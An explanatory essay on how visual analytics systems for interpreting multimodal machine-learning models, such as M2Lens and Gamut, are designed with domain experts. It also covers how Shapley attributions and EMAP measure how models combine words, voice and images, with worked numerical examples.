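# Visual analytics systems for interpreting machine-learning models and multimodal data: how they are designed and how they are evaluated with domain experts

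## What is a visual analytics system, and why build one for a multimodal model?

A visual analytics system is software that combines automated data analysis with interactive displays to help a person reason about the results. The automated part does work that people do slowly or badly, such as sifting millions of records or fitting a statistical model to them. The displays let an analyst notice something odd in the results, select it and rerun the analysis on that part alone. Climate researchers, network-security staff and fraud investigators were among the early users. Since about 2016, researchers have also built many systems to examine machine-learning models. Some of these models are multimodal, meaning they take several kinds of input, or modalities, at once, such as text, images, sound and tables of measurements.

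### From analysing data to analysing models

The field got its name and its first research agenda from the United States government. According to *Walking the Path* (Wong, Rose and colleagues, 2006), researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a centre for visual analytics in 2004, under the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security. A year later the centre led a panel from universities, industry and government that drew up research priorities. *Illuminating the Path* (Cook and Thomas, 2005), the book form of that agenda, defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". This definition emphasises the person who reasons and leaves open what the computer does behind the interface, so a program that only drew good charts could arguably meet it.

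*Visual Analytics* (2010), a book from the European research project VisMaster, requires automated analysis as well as interactive visualisation. Its diagram of the process has data, visualisations, models and knowledge as its four parts. An analyst can start by fitting a model to the data, then inspect it on screen and adjust its parameters, or start by exploring the data by eye, then check any hunch with an automated method. Going back and forth between the two exposes misleading intermediate results early. In 1996, Ben Shneiderman had proposed that displays give an overview first, then let people zoom and filter, then supply details on demand. VisMaster put analysis before the overview, because an overview of a very large dataset hides the patterns people need to see to decide where to zoom.

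The models in VisMaster's diagram are tools for studying something else, as when a climate scientist fits a model to learn about the climate. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) made the model itself the object of study in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*. They observed that data scientists often picked models on accuracy alone, and that the models were often too complicated to understand by examining their internal workings. But anyone can study such a model by varying its inputs and watching the output.

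Their system Prospector does this with a partial dependence curve. For a model that predicts a patient's risk of disease, the software sets blood glucose to the same value in every patient record, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for the next glucose value. The curve plots these averages against glucose. Krause and colleagues expected risk to rise with glucose, but the curve dipped sharply at the average glucose value. A histogram below the curve showed that most patients had exactly that value, because whoever prepared the data had filled in missing laboratory results with the average. A reading at that value therefore carried almost no information about how the patient fared. An accuracy score would not have revealed this fault, and both charts were needed to explain it.

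In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) identified 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 that used visualisation to interpret machine-learning models through their data, 81 of them on deep learning. The three broad goals they describe are to understand a model, diagnose its failures and refine it. They classify the input data into five types: tables, sequences, arrays, graphs and multimodal data.

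### One clip, three modalities

A single short video can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. In it, a person looks into a camera and says, "(Umm) this movie was excellent." Wang, He and colleagues (2021) used this clip to present *M2Lens*, a visual analytics system for models that judge sentiment. These models estimate the speaker's attitude on a scale from −3 (strongly negative) to 3 (strongly positive).

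The clip's three modalities are the words, the voice and the face. Software converts them into data for the model. It turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, measures 74 properties of the voice, such as pitch, and codes the face in each frame as movements of 35 "action units", which correspond to facial muscles. Each measurable property is called a feature. The score the model returns is its prediction, and its error is the gap between that prediction and the score that human annotators gave.

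A feature attribution is a number that measures how far a feature pushed one prediction up or down. Wang, He and colleagues calculated attributions with SHAP, a family of methods that average a feature's effect over the different orders in which features could be added. One of the two models they examined was EF-LSTM, an older design that joins the features of all three modalities at each word before processing them. In this model every word in the clip had a small positive attribution of less than 0.1, even "excellent", which one would expect to have a large positive one. Pitch was the most influential voice feature, and it had a negative attribution although the speaker sounded high-spirited.

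An explanation of a single case like this is a local explanation. A subset explanation covers a group of cases, such as all the clips with a high-pitched voice, where pitch also pulled EF-LSTM's predictions down. A global explanation covers the whole dataset, where voice had the most influence on this model of the three modalities, followed by words. An analyst needs all three levels, because pitch's negative effect in one clip might be a quirk of that recording, while the global explanation shows that voice matters a great deal but not that the model uses it wrongly.

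The clip comes from CMU-MOSEI, a collection that Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018) assembled from YouTube videos of one person talking to the camera and described in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*. They took at most ten videos from any channel. Over three months, fourteen judges checked 5,000 candidates and kept 3,228, which the researchers cut into 23,453 sentences, nearly 66 hours in all. (Wang, He and colleagues give the number of clips as 23,454.) The 1,000 speakers are counted by channel, because checking identities by hand was not feasible. Three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each sentence after watching a five-minute training video. According to Liang, Salakhutdinov and Morency (2018), in *Computational Modeling of Human Multimodal Language*, the video defined sentiment as the speaker's attitude towards the topic being discussed. The "true" score of a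 clip is therefore based on a few workers' judgements of about seven seconds of speech.

Reviews of all kinds make up only 16.2% of the videos, although Wang, He and colleagues describe the whole collection as film reviews. The rest cover 249 other topics, of which debates and consulting are the most common. Some clips are harder than the one about the excellent film. In one, a speaker says "All I can say is he's a pretty average guy" in a disappointed voice, with a smile that contradicts it.

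### What an accuracy score leaves out

Zadeh and colleagues tested models on CMU-MOSEI that received only one modality. The best model given only the words sorted clips into positive and negative with 74.3% accuracy. The best given only the voice reached 74.2%, and the best given only the face reached 73.9%. Their own model, which used all three, reached 76.9%. Models that use entirely different evidence can score almost the same, so an accuracy of 76.9% doesn't show whether a model used the words, the voice or the face. These models date from 2018, but the problem remains. Some of the accuracy may not come from the clips' content, because the labels lean towards the positive. Zadeh and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model that always answers "positive".

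An obvious way to check whether a model relies on a modality is to remove it and measure the change in accuracy. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice questions from the medical journal JAMA that pair a short case description with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both since superseded, scored 84.84% and 84.75% with the images. Without them, Gemini fell to 74.93%, while o3 fell only to 82.65%. The researchers also assembled 175 questions from another journal's set for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. GPT-5 still answered 37.71% of these correctly without the image, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

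Newer tests have had similar results. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.63% accuracy on medical image questions with the full input and 53.96% with the text alone. Text-only accuracy dropped to 5.21% on a set of 1,000 questions that the researchers built with fewer clues in the text.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, swapped images as well as removing them, because a score without the image partly reflects how a model handles missing input. One of their eight systems declined to answer without an image. For the swaps, they kept each yes-or-no question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, either one with the same finding or one without it. A model that uses the image should keep its answer when the finding is the same and change it when it is not. LLaVA-Med-7B,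 a model built for medicine, answered Yes every time. Four systems responded to the image, but they still kept about half of their previously correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. A medical language model that received no image scored 55.3% over the 2,548 questions, ahead of two systems that received it. It scored 91.8% on a part of the test where the finding was always present, where always answering Yes would have scored 100%.

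None of this requires an interactive display, but a display can help analysts find problems they didn't know to look for. Swapping X-rays is an easier and more convincing way to test whether a model uses them than any chart, but the experimenter has to know beforehand what to swap. Krause and colleagues discovered missing glucose values when they investigated a dip in a Prospector curve. They wouldn't have needed Prospector if they had already been looking for missing values. VisMaster lists "detect the expected and discover the unexpected" among the aims of visual analytics, and discovering the unexpected is the better argument for building these systems. Such a discovery is still a hypothesis, and swapping or removing an input is a good way to test it.

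### Why one explanation per modality is not enough

Explanation methods for single modalities already existed when researchers began to build these systems. Software could draw a heatmap over the pixels that mattered to an image model, or highlight the words that mattered to a language model. A simple way to explain a multimodal model is to run both methods on it and show the results side by side.

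Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, grants that such a pair is better than nothing but argues that it can still mislead. In his hypothetical example, a model receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia, although a clinician sees no sign of it on the X-ray. The heatmap marks regions of the lung and the highlighter marks words about symptoms. Both look medically sensible, so the clinician may suppose that the model checked the notes against the image, when it actually based its prediction on the phrase "common cold" and did not use the image. LLaVA-Med-7B's constant answer of Yes shows that this situation does occur.

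There is a further problem even when a model uses every modality. Consider an invented sentiment model that has learned something about sarcasm and gives these scores:

| | Warm voice | Sarcastic voice |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" | +2 | −2 |
| "Terrible" | −2 | −2 |

Suppose that replacing "terrible" with "excellent" raises a model's output by four points when the speaker's voice is warm, but has no effect when it is sarcastic. An explanation that gives the word a single effect, such as the average of two points, is wrong for both voices. Explaining the voice alone has the same problem, because the voice matters only when the word is "excellent". A list of separate effects, however accurate, can't capture what the model has learned about the combination. Researchers call this part of a model's output a feature interaction.

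Wang, He and colleagues made a related complaint about the tools of 2021. Methods such as SHAP usually explained one case in one modality, and they offered no easy way to learn how a model behaves in general when, say, positive words come with a sad voice. Agarwal concludes that people should stop using single-modality explanations for multimodal models altogether. That seems too strong, because a heatmap that highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray is still useful. But it cannot show how the model combines modalities, which is what distinguishes a multimodal model from several separate ones.

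### Three kinds of user

These displays are meant for three groups of readers. Developers build the model and can change it. If pitch misleads a sentiment model, a developer can drop the feature and retrain. Machine-learning researchers who know the application may not have built the model, but they know how such models work and which mistakes are common in, for example, speech or sentiment. Specialists such as clinicians and meteorologists know the subject but usually not the model. A radiologist can see at once that a lung is clear but may not know what a negative attribution means.

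The glucose fault shows why the difference matters. The dip looks suspicious only to someone who knows that risk should rise with glucose, and explaining it requires knowing that data scientists often fill missing values with averages. A doctor alone might have mistaken the dip for a discovery about patients, and a programmer with no medical knowledge might have seen nothing wrong.

Published papers call people of all three kinds "domain experts". The three who tried M2Lens were two researchers who had published on multimodal language analysis and a senior software engineer with five years' experience building emotion-recognition applications. Their approval is evidence that people who already understand such models can use the system, but their sessions did not test whether a psychologist or a market researcher could.

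## How do designers find out what experts need to know about a model?

Designers of visual analytics systems usually read about earlier systems, talk to a few people who might use the new one, and write a list of requirements. They then build a prototype, show it to the same people and revise it. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) traces research on these systems to two guides, one on the decisions that go into a design and the other on the steps of a project with experts. Neither guide is specific to machine learning.

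### Four levels of decision

*A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) splits the design of a display into four levels, and the designer's answer at each level is the starting point for the next.

The first level is the domain problem, meaning what the users are trying to do, in their own vocabulary. The description must be specific enough to design for. A biologist's wish to study gene activity alongside a network of gene interactions is narrow enough, but "cure disease" is too broad. At the second level, abstraction, the designer translates the problem into generic operations, such as sorting or finding anomalies, and generic data types, such as tables and networks. The designer then chooses the charts and user actions, which Munzner calls visual encoding and interaction, and finally writes algorithms that draw them quickly enough. In *Visualization Analysis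 & Design*, she later reduced the first two levels to three questions about who the users are, what they see, and why they are looking at it.

| Level | How a design can fail | Check before the system exists | Check once it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain problem | The users don't have this problem | Interview and observe them | See whether they adopt the tool |
| Abstraction | The operations and data don't solve the problem | None listed | Let users try it on their own work, ideally over a long period |
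| Visual encoding and interaction | The display doesn't get the information across | Justify the design by known principles of perception | Measure people's speed and errors in a laboratory |
| Algorithm | The software is too slow | Analyse the computation in theory | Measure running time and memory |

Abstraction is the only level with nothing in the third column, and Munzner thinks it is often the hardest to get right. Paper mock-ups can give some early feedback, but designers often take the first abstraction that comes to mind and start drawing. Many early visualisations of the web assumed that people who got lost while browsing needed a map of the links between pages. People don't need such a map to find a page, so even a well-drawn one only added to their mental effort.

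Because errors pass down from level to level, a failed test is hard to interpret. If users dislike a system, the cause may be a wrong abstraction or a bad chart. A successful test can also mislead. If experimenters set the tasks, a laboratory experiment may show that people read a chart quickly and accurately, but not that anyone does those tasks at work. Munzner acknowledges that her model is simplified, and she doubts that complex reasoning breaks down completely into small operations.

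### Running a project with experts

The second guide, *Design Study Methodology* by Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner (2012), draws on 21 of their own projects, at least three of which they count as failures. It describes nine stages. Before a project, researchers learn the visualisation literature, narrow down their possible collaborators and assign roles to those they choose. During the project, they discover the problem, design a solution, implement it and deploy it to users. Afterwards, they reflect on what the project taught them about design and write it up. The stages overlap, and returning to an earlier one is normal. The first of the 32 pitfalls they list is skipping ahead, typically by writing the software before talking to any experts.

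A project needs at least one front-line analyst, who will use the tool, and the approval of a gatekeeper, who can stop the work or withhold the data. Sedlmair and colleagues warn against mistaking a "fellow tool builder" for an analyst. In WikeVis, one of their failed projects, an enthusiastic tool builder promised to introduce them to analysts with data. The gatekeeper then told them that there was no data yet and that the analysts were too busy to meet them until a tool was ready. The team built a prototype using made-up data and the tool builder's vague description, and gave up after months of work. In another project, PowerSetViewer, which took two years, four researchers wrote a fast and elegant algorithm while waiting for real data. When the data came, they found that they had designed the algorithm for the wrong abstraction.

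Sedlmair and colleagues say that asking experts what they need is necessary in the discovery stage but usually not enough, because most people can't accurately describe how they analyse data. Silent observation didn't work for them because much of the analysis happens in the analyst's head. They had better results with contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people at their real work and interrupts with questions. They also found that experts like to propose charts, and that researchers often have to steer them back to their problems.

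Researchers then have to check each abstraction with the experts, because similar-looking problems may need opposite treatment. In one genome-assembly project, the software stored pieces of sequence as the nodes of a network and their overlaps as the links. The biologists often sketched the pieces as links and the overlaps as nodes, and a display that followed their sketches worked very well. When Sedlmair and colleagues proposed the same swap in a project of their own, the experts reacted with "shock and horror".

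Sedlmair and colleagues recommend automating a task, rather than building a display for it, when the task is precisely defined and all the relevant information is already in the computer. One example is checking whether a model's answer changes when someone swaps the X-ray. Displays suit vaguer tasks that depend partly on knowledge found only in an expert's head, such as a clinician's sense that a risk curve has the wrong shape.

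### From a question to a display: M2Lens

Wang and colleagues listed four requirements for M2Lens, the system for sentiment models, and attached seven questions to the first three.

| Requirement | Questions | Where the user finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Show the model's performance | Q1. How are the errors distributed overall? Q2. Which cases have large or small errors? | Overview of the dataset (Q1); list of single clips (Q2) |
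| R2. Reveal what the modalities contribute | Q3. How does each modality influence the predictions? Q4. Which modalities dominate, and which complement or conflict with each other? Q5. How do these three patterns influence the predictions? | Overview of the dataset |
| R3. Identify the influence of features | Q6. Which sets of features contribute most to positive or negative predictions? Q7. Which features does the model treat as important, and are they plausible? | Displays of groups of clips (Q6); list of single clips (Q7) |
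| R4. Support exploration at several levels and from several angles | None of its own | All the displays together |

The fourth question shows how the translation works. A developer might ask which modalities dominate in order to change how much weight the model gives to each. One of the experts who tried M2Lens had a different reason for asking. His domain problem was running the model on cheap devices, where he could drop the other modalities if a few dominated.

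A computer can't count cases of dominance until someone defines dominance. Wang and colleagues add up the attributions of all the features in a modality, which gives every clip three numbers, one each for words, voice and face. A rule then labels a clip as dominance, roughly, if one modality accounts for a large enough share of the total influence and pushes in the same direction as the total. Other clips are labeled complement, conflict or "others". The question can then be answered with generic table operations, such as grouping the clips by label, counting each group, ranking the groups by influence, and comparing the three modalities within each group.

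The overview, called the Summary View, draws each group as a set of coloured strips whose width shows the number of clips, with the most influential group at the top. In an earlier version, bands ran from the modalities to the groups, and their thickness showed how much each group mattered to the predictions. An expert objected that each group should also show which modalities dominated and how often, which is the question in Q4. The designers therefore added charts to the groups and rearranged the whole as a tree. At the algorithm level, the slow step was computing the attributions, which took about 25 minutes for 2,000 clips.

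The definition of dominance determines much of what a user can learn. If one word in a clip has an attribution of +1 and another has −1, they cancel, and the words count as having no influence even though the model relied on both. A user who asked whether the words mattered might reasonably expect to be told that they did. Improving the strips would not fix this, because the information is lost before the software draws anything.

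Designers also have little shared vocabulary for tasks such as "find out which modality dominates", which fall between small operations, such as "sort", and broad aims, such as "confirm a hypothesis". There are good lists of small operations and of broad aims, but *The Nested Blocks and Guidelines Model*, a later extension of Munzner's scheme, identifies the lack of mid-level task lists as an open problem.

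### One collaborator for five months

Wang and colleagues derived their requirements by surveying papers on multimodal language and earlier tools for interpreting models, and by working for about five months with one researcher in language processing and multimodal machine learning, who was also a co-author of the paper.

Co-authorship is acceptable in itself. Sedlmair and colleagues treat it as a normal role for a collaborator, and someone who works on a project for months will correct misunderstandings that would go unnoticed in a one-hour interview. The three experts who later tried the system had not used it before, and two of them praised the summaries of dominance, complement and conflict, so at least a few people besides the co-author shared the need behind Q4.

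But the paper names two audiences, the people who develop multimodal models and the people who use them. The co-author could speak for the developers, but as a stand-in for a market researcher deciding whether to trust a model's scores, he was closer to the fellow tool builder that Sedlmair and colleagues warn about. The wording of the questions fits this, since only someone who already thinks of a model as a combination of modalities would ask which one dominates. A market researcher might ask instead whether the model works for older speakers, or how far off a typical score is. Q1 and Q2 partly cover the size of the error, but none of the seven questions directly covers older speakers.

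The list of requirements also left out some of what developers needed. After 50 minutes with the system, one expert asked for a way to compare two models, and two asked for a way to correct errors in the dataset, such as a transcript that didn't match its video. Designers who work with only one collaborator can't tell a shared need from a personal habit, and they can't notice needs that the collaborator doesn't have.

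### Building a system to learn what people want

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut* mainly to find out why data scientists want explanations and how they use them. It was a design probe, a working tool that researchers give to people to learn about them. The team thought that data scientists would talk more concretely about interpreting models with a real tool in front of them.

They began with a literature survey, as Wang and colleagues did, but they also interviewed nine people, four senior machine-learning researchers and five practitioners. They asked what questions a person should be able to put to a model, and condensed the answers into six capabilities, which they illustrated with a model that predicts house prices:

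- Explain one prediction: which features of this house led to its price?
- Compare predictions: what distinguishes these five houses and their prices?
- Ask "what if": how would the price change with an extra bedroom?
- Find similar cases: which other houses have similar features or prices?
- Locate regions of error: can I trust the price of a new house if the model learned mostly from old ones?
- Rank the features: which matter most overall?

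Gamut displays a generalized additive model, which predicts by adding up one curve per feature:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to x_M are the features, and each f is a curve that converts a feature's value into an amount to add or subtract. Anyone who can read a line chart can read the whole model. In one example, the model predicted nearly the same price for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620, although the quality rating added $22,295 to the first and subtracted $14,340 from the second.

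The researchers invited 200 data scientists at a large technology company, and 12 took part. Half had only a year's experience with machine learning. Each session lasted an hour and a half. Participants picked two models, wrote down their guesses about each, and then thought aloud while using Gamut to answer about ten prepared questions per model.

Participants wanted explanations for several reasons. Some wanted to improve a model. Many used models to learn about large datasets, which one called "a data digging process". Nearly all had to explain models to colleagues who would decide whether to use them, and these colleagues needed simpler explanations than the participants did. Novices tended to prefer explanations of single cases and more experienced people the curves, while the most expert moved easily between the two. Participants also quickly made sense of explanations without first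 asking whether they were correct.

The sessions also corrected the list of six capabilities that had come out of the interviews. Participants asked "what if" constantly but, to the researchers' surprise, sorted by similar cases only a couple of times each, although finding similar cases was on the list. People don't always use what they say they need, and designers can see this only by watching them use a working tool. The prepared questions weaken this evidence somewhat, because the researchers wrote them to exercise the six capabilities and so steered what people did.

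Gamut and M2Lens overlap only partly. None of M2Lens's seven questions is a "what if" question, and Gamut has nothing like Q4 or Q5. This is partly because Gamut's model is a sum of separate curves, which contains no feature interactions and could not have learned that "excellent" means something else in a sarcastic voice. One Gamut participant, who had a doctorate in statistics, raised this limitation. All twelve participants were data scientists, so the study shows that needs vary with experience within one profession, but it does not cover clinicians or psychologists.

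### Do the methods suit the task?

Zhang (2025), in *Complex Cognition*, compares the three main ways of gathering requirements directly from users. Questionnaires reach many people, so their results are the most likely to apply to others. The designers of one system for labelling sports videos sent a questionnaire to about 600 members of two online communities to learn which events in a match fans cared about. Interviews go deeper, but their results depend on the questions and on whom the researchers choose. The same team interviewed sports researchers and analysts. Field observation captures what people do in their normal work, along with much that is irrelevant. In a project on self-driving cars, designers used it to learn which modules and settings engineers relied on.

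Zhang's main objection applies to all three. Visual analytics borrowed its methods from human-computer interaction research, which concentrates on actions that take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, such as finding an icon. Analysis takes minutes or hours, and analysts often don't know at the start what would count as an answer. A football coach who wants the best line-up against a particular opponent first has to decide what "best" means. Zhang argues that methods made for quick tasks lead designers to collect the wrong kind of requirement.

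As evidence, Zhang took 1,048 requirements from 230 papers on visual analytics systems, published between 2007 and 2021, and sorted them into two kinds. About 56% concerned simple interaction, such as filtering data or adjusting a view. This doesn't prove that designers neglected reasoning, since every analysis tool needs filters, and designers who list five requirements about filters and one about reasoning may still have spent most of their effort on reasoning. He also points to a yearly visual analytics contest where many teams used the same easy-to-use commercial software but produced analyses of very different quality. This shows that ease of use isn't enough, though the teams presumably also differed in skill.

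His remedy is for designers to ask experts about their reasoning, including how they define a vague problem, what they assume when information is missing, which approaches they consider and drop, and which past problems they draw on. When designers observe experts at work, they should ask them to think aloud.

By this standard the M2Lens requirements do fairly well, because they are about the model and hardly mention buttons and filters. But most of the seven questions can be answered with facts that the software looks up or adds up. Only the end of Q7, whether the important features are plausible, calls for an expert's judgement. None of the questions covers the next step, testing a cause the expert suspects. Gamut's "what if" function does support that step.

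Zhang's criticism applies more to practice than to the guides. Munzner had already doubted that complex reasoning can be reduced to small operations, and Sedlmair and colleagues gave up silent observation because it didn't show them what people were thinking. Contextual inquiry comes close to what Zhang recommends.

### The designers' defence

Wu and colleagues asked 24 researchers, who had led work on 47 systems, what criticisms reviewers had made, and sorted the answers into 36 types. Three of these concern requirements: the paper doesn't make clear who the users are, doesn't explain how the designers studied the problem, or doesn't translate the problem into general terms. They then asked 17 researchers how they would reply to the criticisms.

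Several of the researchers accepted the criticisms, and one complained that many papers skip over how the designers came to understand the problem. But they also said the work is hard, because experts' problems are often poorly defined at the start and take repeated meetings to understand. Few experts have time for this, which favours working with a small number of committed collaborators over a large sample. Many of the researchers saw solving the problem at hand as their main contribution, and some said that a system built to do this doesn't have to suit anyone else.

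Sedlmair and colleagues argue that a tool for a handful of people can still be valuable research, and that another designer needn't arrive at the same system, as long as the first one is useful. Designing for so few people carries a practical risk, though. The biologist for whom they designed a system called MizBee finished the relevant analysis before the tool was ready, so they had to find a second biologist to test it.

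This is a good defence of a system for one laboratory, but a weaker one of M2Lens, which its designers offered to developers and users of multimodal models in general. Wu and colleagues concede that when designs are based on a small group's feedback, that feedback may not be representative. They also list M2Lens among the award-winning systems of 2021, so the field's reviewers evidently accepted how its designers had worked. Huamin Qu co-wrote both papers, and all the people interviewed were researchers who build such systems, so the defence comes from the same circle of researchers.

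Wu and colleagues describe a team whose member spent a year inside the experts' research group, which few projects could do. Gamut's nine interviews took much less time. Nine more interviews, with people who use sentiment models but don't build them, would have added little time to the five months of work on M2Lens and would probably have shown whether such people ask about dominance.

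## How is the combination of modalities calculated?

Two calculations underlie most displays of how a model combines its inputs. The first, used in M2Lens, gives each modality a number so that the numbers add up to the prediction. The second measures how far the prediction departs from any such sum. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit for inspecting multimodal models, and this second calculation is its main addition. Researchers call both results "interactions" between modalities, although a clip can show either without the other.

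### Dividing a prediction between words and voice

The method of division comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a fair way to split a payout among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features of an input as the players and the model's prediction as the payout. The Shapley value of feature i is

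φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result is the average change that i makes when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

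Two modalities can be added in only two orders. Suppose a sentiment model scores a clip 0 with neither words nor voice, +1.0 with the words alone, −0.5 with the voice alone, and +0.2 with both.

| Order | Change from the words | Change from the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Words first | +1.0 | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 |
| Voice first | 0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.85 | −0.65 |

The two shares add up to the prediction of +0.2, whereas the separate effects alone add up to 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5. The difference of −0.3 is the feature interaction, v(both) − v(words) − v(voice) + v(neither). The Shapley formula assigns half of it to each modality, so the words get 1.0 − 0.15 = +0.85 and the voice gets −0.5 − 0.15 = −0.65.

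If the model instead scores the same clip +0.5 when it receives both the words and the voice, the shares become +1.0 for the words and −0.5 for the voice. The shares still have opposite signs, but the interaction term is zero because the voice lowers the score by half a point whatever the speaker says.

"Interaction" can mean that words and voice push in opposite directions, or that the effect of the words depends on the voice. The signs of the shares show only whether words and voice push in opposite directions. A model that always adds 0.85 for these words and subtracts 0.65 for this voice would produce exactly the shares in the table, even though the effect of the words would not depend on the voice.

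### What replaces a missing voice

Most models can't run with part of the input missing, so the software has to replace it with something. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. To estimate it, they usually assume that the features are independent and fill the gaps with averages or with values from other cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews the ways of filling the gaps and points out that they agree only when the features are independent. Words and voices are not independent, so software that combines the word "excellent" with the voice of someone complaining tests the model on a clip unlike most of those it was trained on.

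The choice of comparison can change an explanation. The invented sarcasm model gives +2 to "excellent" in a warm voice and −2 to every other combination. To explain the +2, an analyst might compare it with "terrible" in a sarcastic voice. Changing only the word or only the voice leaves the score at −2, but changing both raises it by four points. The word and the voice each get +2, and the interaction term is +4. If the analyst instead compares it with "terrible" in a warm voice, the word gets +4, and the voice and the interaction term are both 0.

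Each answer is correct for its own comparison, but a bar chart of the attributions doesn't show which comparison the software made. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report with their results.

### How M2Lens labels a clip

M2Lens adds up the SHAP values within each modality, which can give a different result from treating the modality as a single player. Suppose a model adds one point only when two particular words and a certain tone of voice occur together. Each of the three features gets a third of a point, so the words get two thirds in total. If the two words counted as one player, they would get half. A modality that the software splits into many features can therefore receive more credit for a joint effect.

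The three totals, for words, voice and face, then go through a fixed series of tests, which Wang and colleagues print as Algorithm 1:

1. If any of the three totals is no larger than a significance threshold, ignoring its sign, the clip goes to "others".
2. Otherwise, if one modality pushes in the same direction as the overall sum and makes up at least a set share of the overall size of the three totals, the label is dominance.
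3. Otherwise, if two modalities have opposite signs and the overall sum, divided by the overall size, is at or below a conflict threshold, the label is conflict.
4. Otherwise, if two modalities have the same sign, the label is complement.
5. Anything left goes to "others".

A clip in which the words contribute nearly everything, and the voice and face almost nothing, fails the first test and goes to "others", though it looks like the clearest case of dominance. The fourth test always succeeds, because any three nonzero numbers include two with the same sign. "Complement" therefore contains whatever remains after dominance and conflict. Depending on the thresholds, it can include totals of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2, even though the third modality has the opposite sign. As printed, the third test uses the signed sum, so any clip with opposing modalities and a negative total would pass. The software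 presumably uses the absolute value of the sum.

Wang and colleagues choose the three thresholds by optimisation. For each setting, they average the influences in each of the four groups, measure the distances between the groups, and subtract the average influence of "others". They keep the setting with the highest result. This makes the groups as distinct as possible and leaves little of importance unlabelled, which is sensible for an overview. But nobody compared the labels with human judgements of whether a speaker's words and voice conflict. The same three totals could also get a different label if analysts refit the thresholds for a second model.

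In M2Lens, "complement" means only that modalities push the prediction in the same direction, whereas in everyday use it means that each source supplies something the other lacks. The next table shows three models that all score a clip +1 from the words alone and +1 from the voice alone.

| Score from both | Share of the words | Share of the voice | Feature interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
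| +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

In the top row, the voice repeats information the model already has from the words, while in the bottom row the model gets information from the words and voice together that it gets from neither alone. Under M2Lens's definition, words and voice complement each other in all three rows.

Calculating the attributions exactly would require running the model on every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. SHAP therefore estimates the values, and even that took 25 minutes for 2,000 clips.

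### Removing everything that adds up

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of text t and image v additive if its output is f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v), so that each text and each image makes the same contribution whatever it is paired with. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), finds the closest additive model to any trained model and treats the difference between the two models' outputs as interaction.

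The procedure runs the model on every combination of text and image in the dataset, including pairs that never occurred together. For each real pair, it adds the text's average score across all images to the image's average score across all texts, then subtracts the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller total squared error over the pairs.

The sarcasm model is small enough to calculate by hand. Its output averages 0 for "excellent" and −2 for "terrible" over the two voices. Over the two words, it averages 0 for the warm voice and −2 for the sarcastic voice. The overall average is −1.

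| | Model's score | Additive version | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent", warm | +2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = +1 | +1 |
| "Excellent", sarcastic | −2 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | −1 |
| "Terrible", warm | −2 | −2 + 0 + 1 = −1 | −1 |
| "Terrible", sarcastic | −2 | −2 − 2 + 1 = −3 | +1 |

The remainder for "excellent" in a warm voice is +1 here, whereas the interaction term was +4 when the clip was compared with "terrible" in a sarcastic voice. The values differ because EMAP compares each clip with the average of all pairings rather than with a single alternative.

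Hessel and Lee first checked that the method could detect interactions, using artificial data in which the answer depended on multiplying the two inputs together. A neural network scored 99.0%, and its additive version scored 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then tested LXMERT, a leading model at the time for answering questions about images. On one set of questions written so that neither the text nor the image alone was enough, LXMERT scored 70.3% and its additive version 40.5%.

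Surprisingly, in six of seven tasks based on ordinary social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, the additive version did essentially as well as the full model. On one of the sentiment tasks, a flexible model scored 80.9% and its additive version 80.7%, so almost none of its gain over a simple additive model, which scored 76.1%, came from interactions. Many researchers would have taken that gain as evidence that the flexible model had learned how text and image combine. Hessel and Lee warn that these results describe particular models on particular datasets. The results don't show that sentiment in tweets is additive, since the models may have been too weak to learn the interactions or may have seen too few examples.

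EMAP measures the effect of interactions over a dataset but doesn't show where they lie in a single case. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extends it to do this by splitting the model into the additive part and the remainder, then applying LIME to each. LIME is an older method that alters pieces of the input at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a photograph and the question "What is the table made of?", LIME on the whole model highlighted the table and a glass bottle beside it. On the additive part, it highlighted the bottle, a wine glass and the table, since any of them might suggest the answer "glass". On the remainder, it highlighted only the table.

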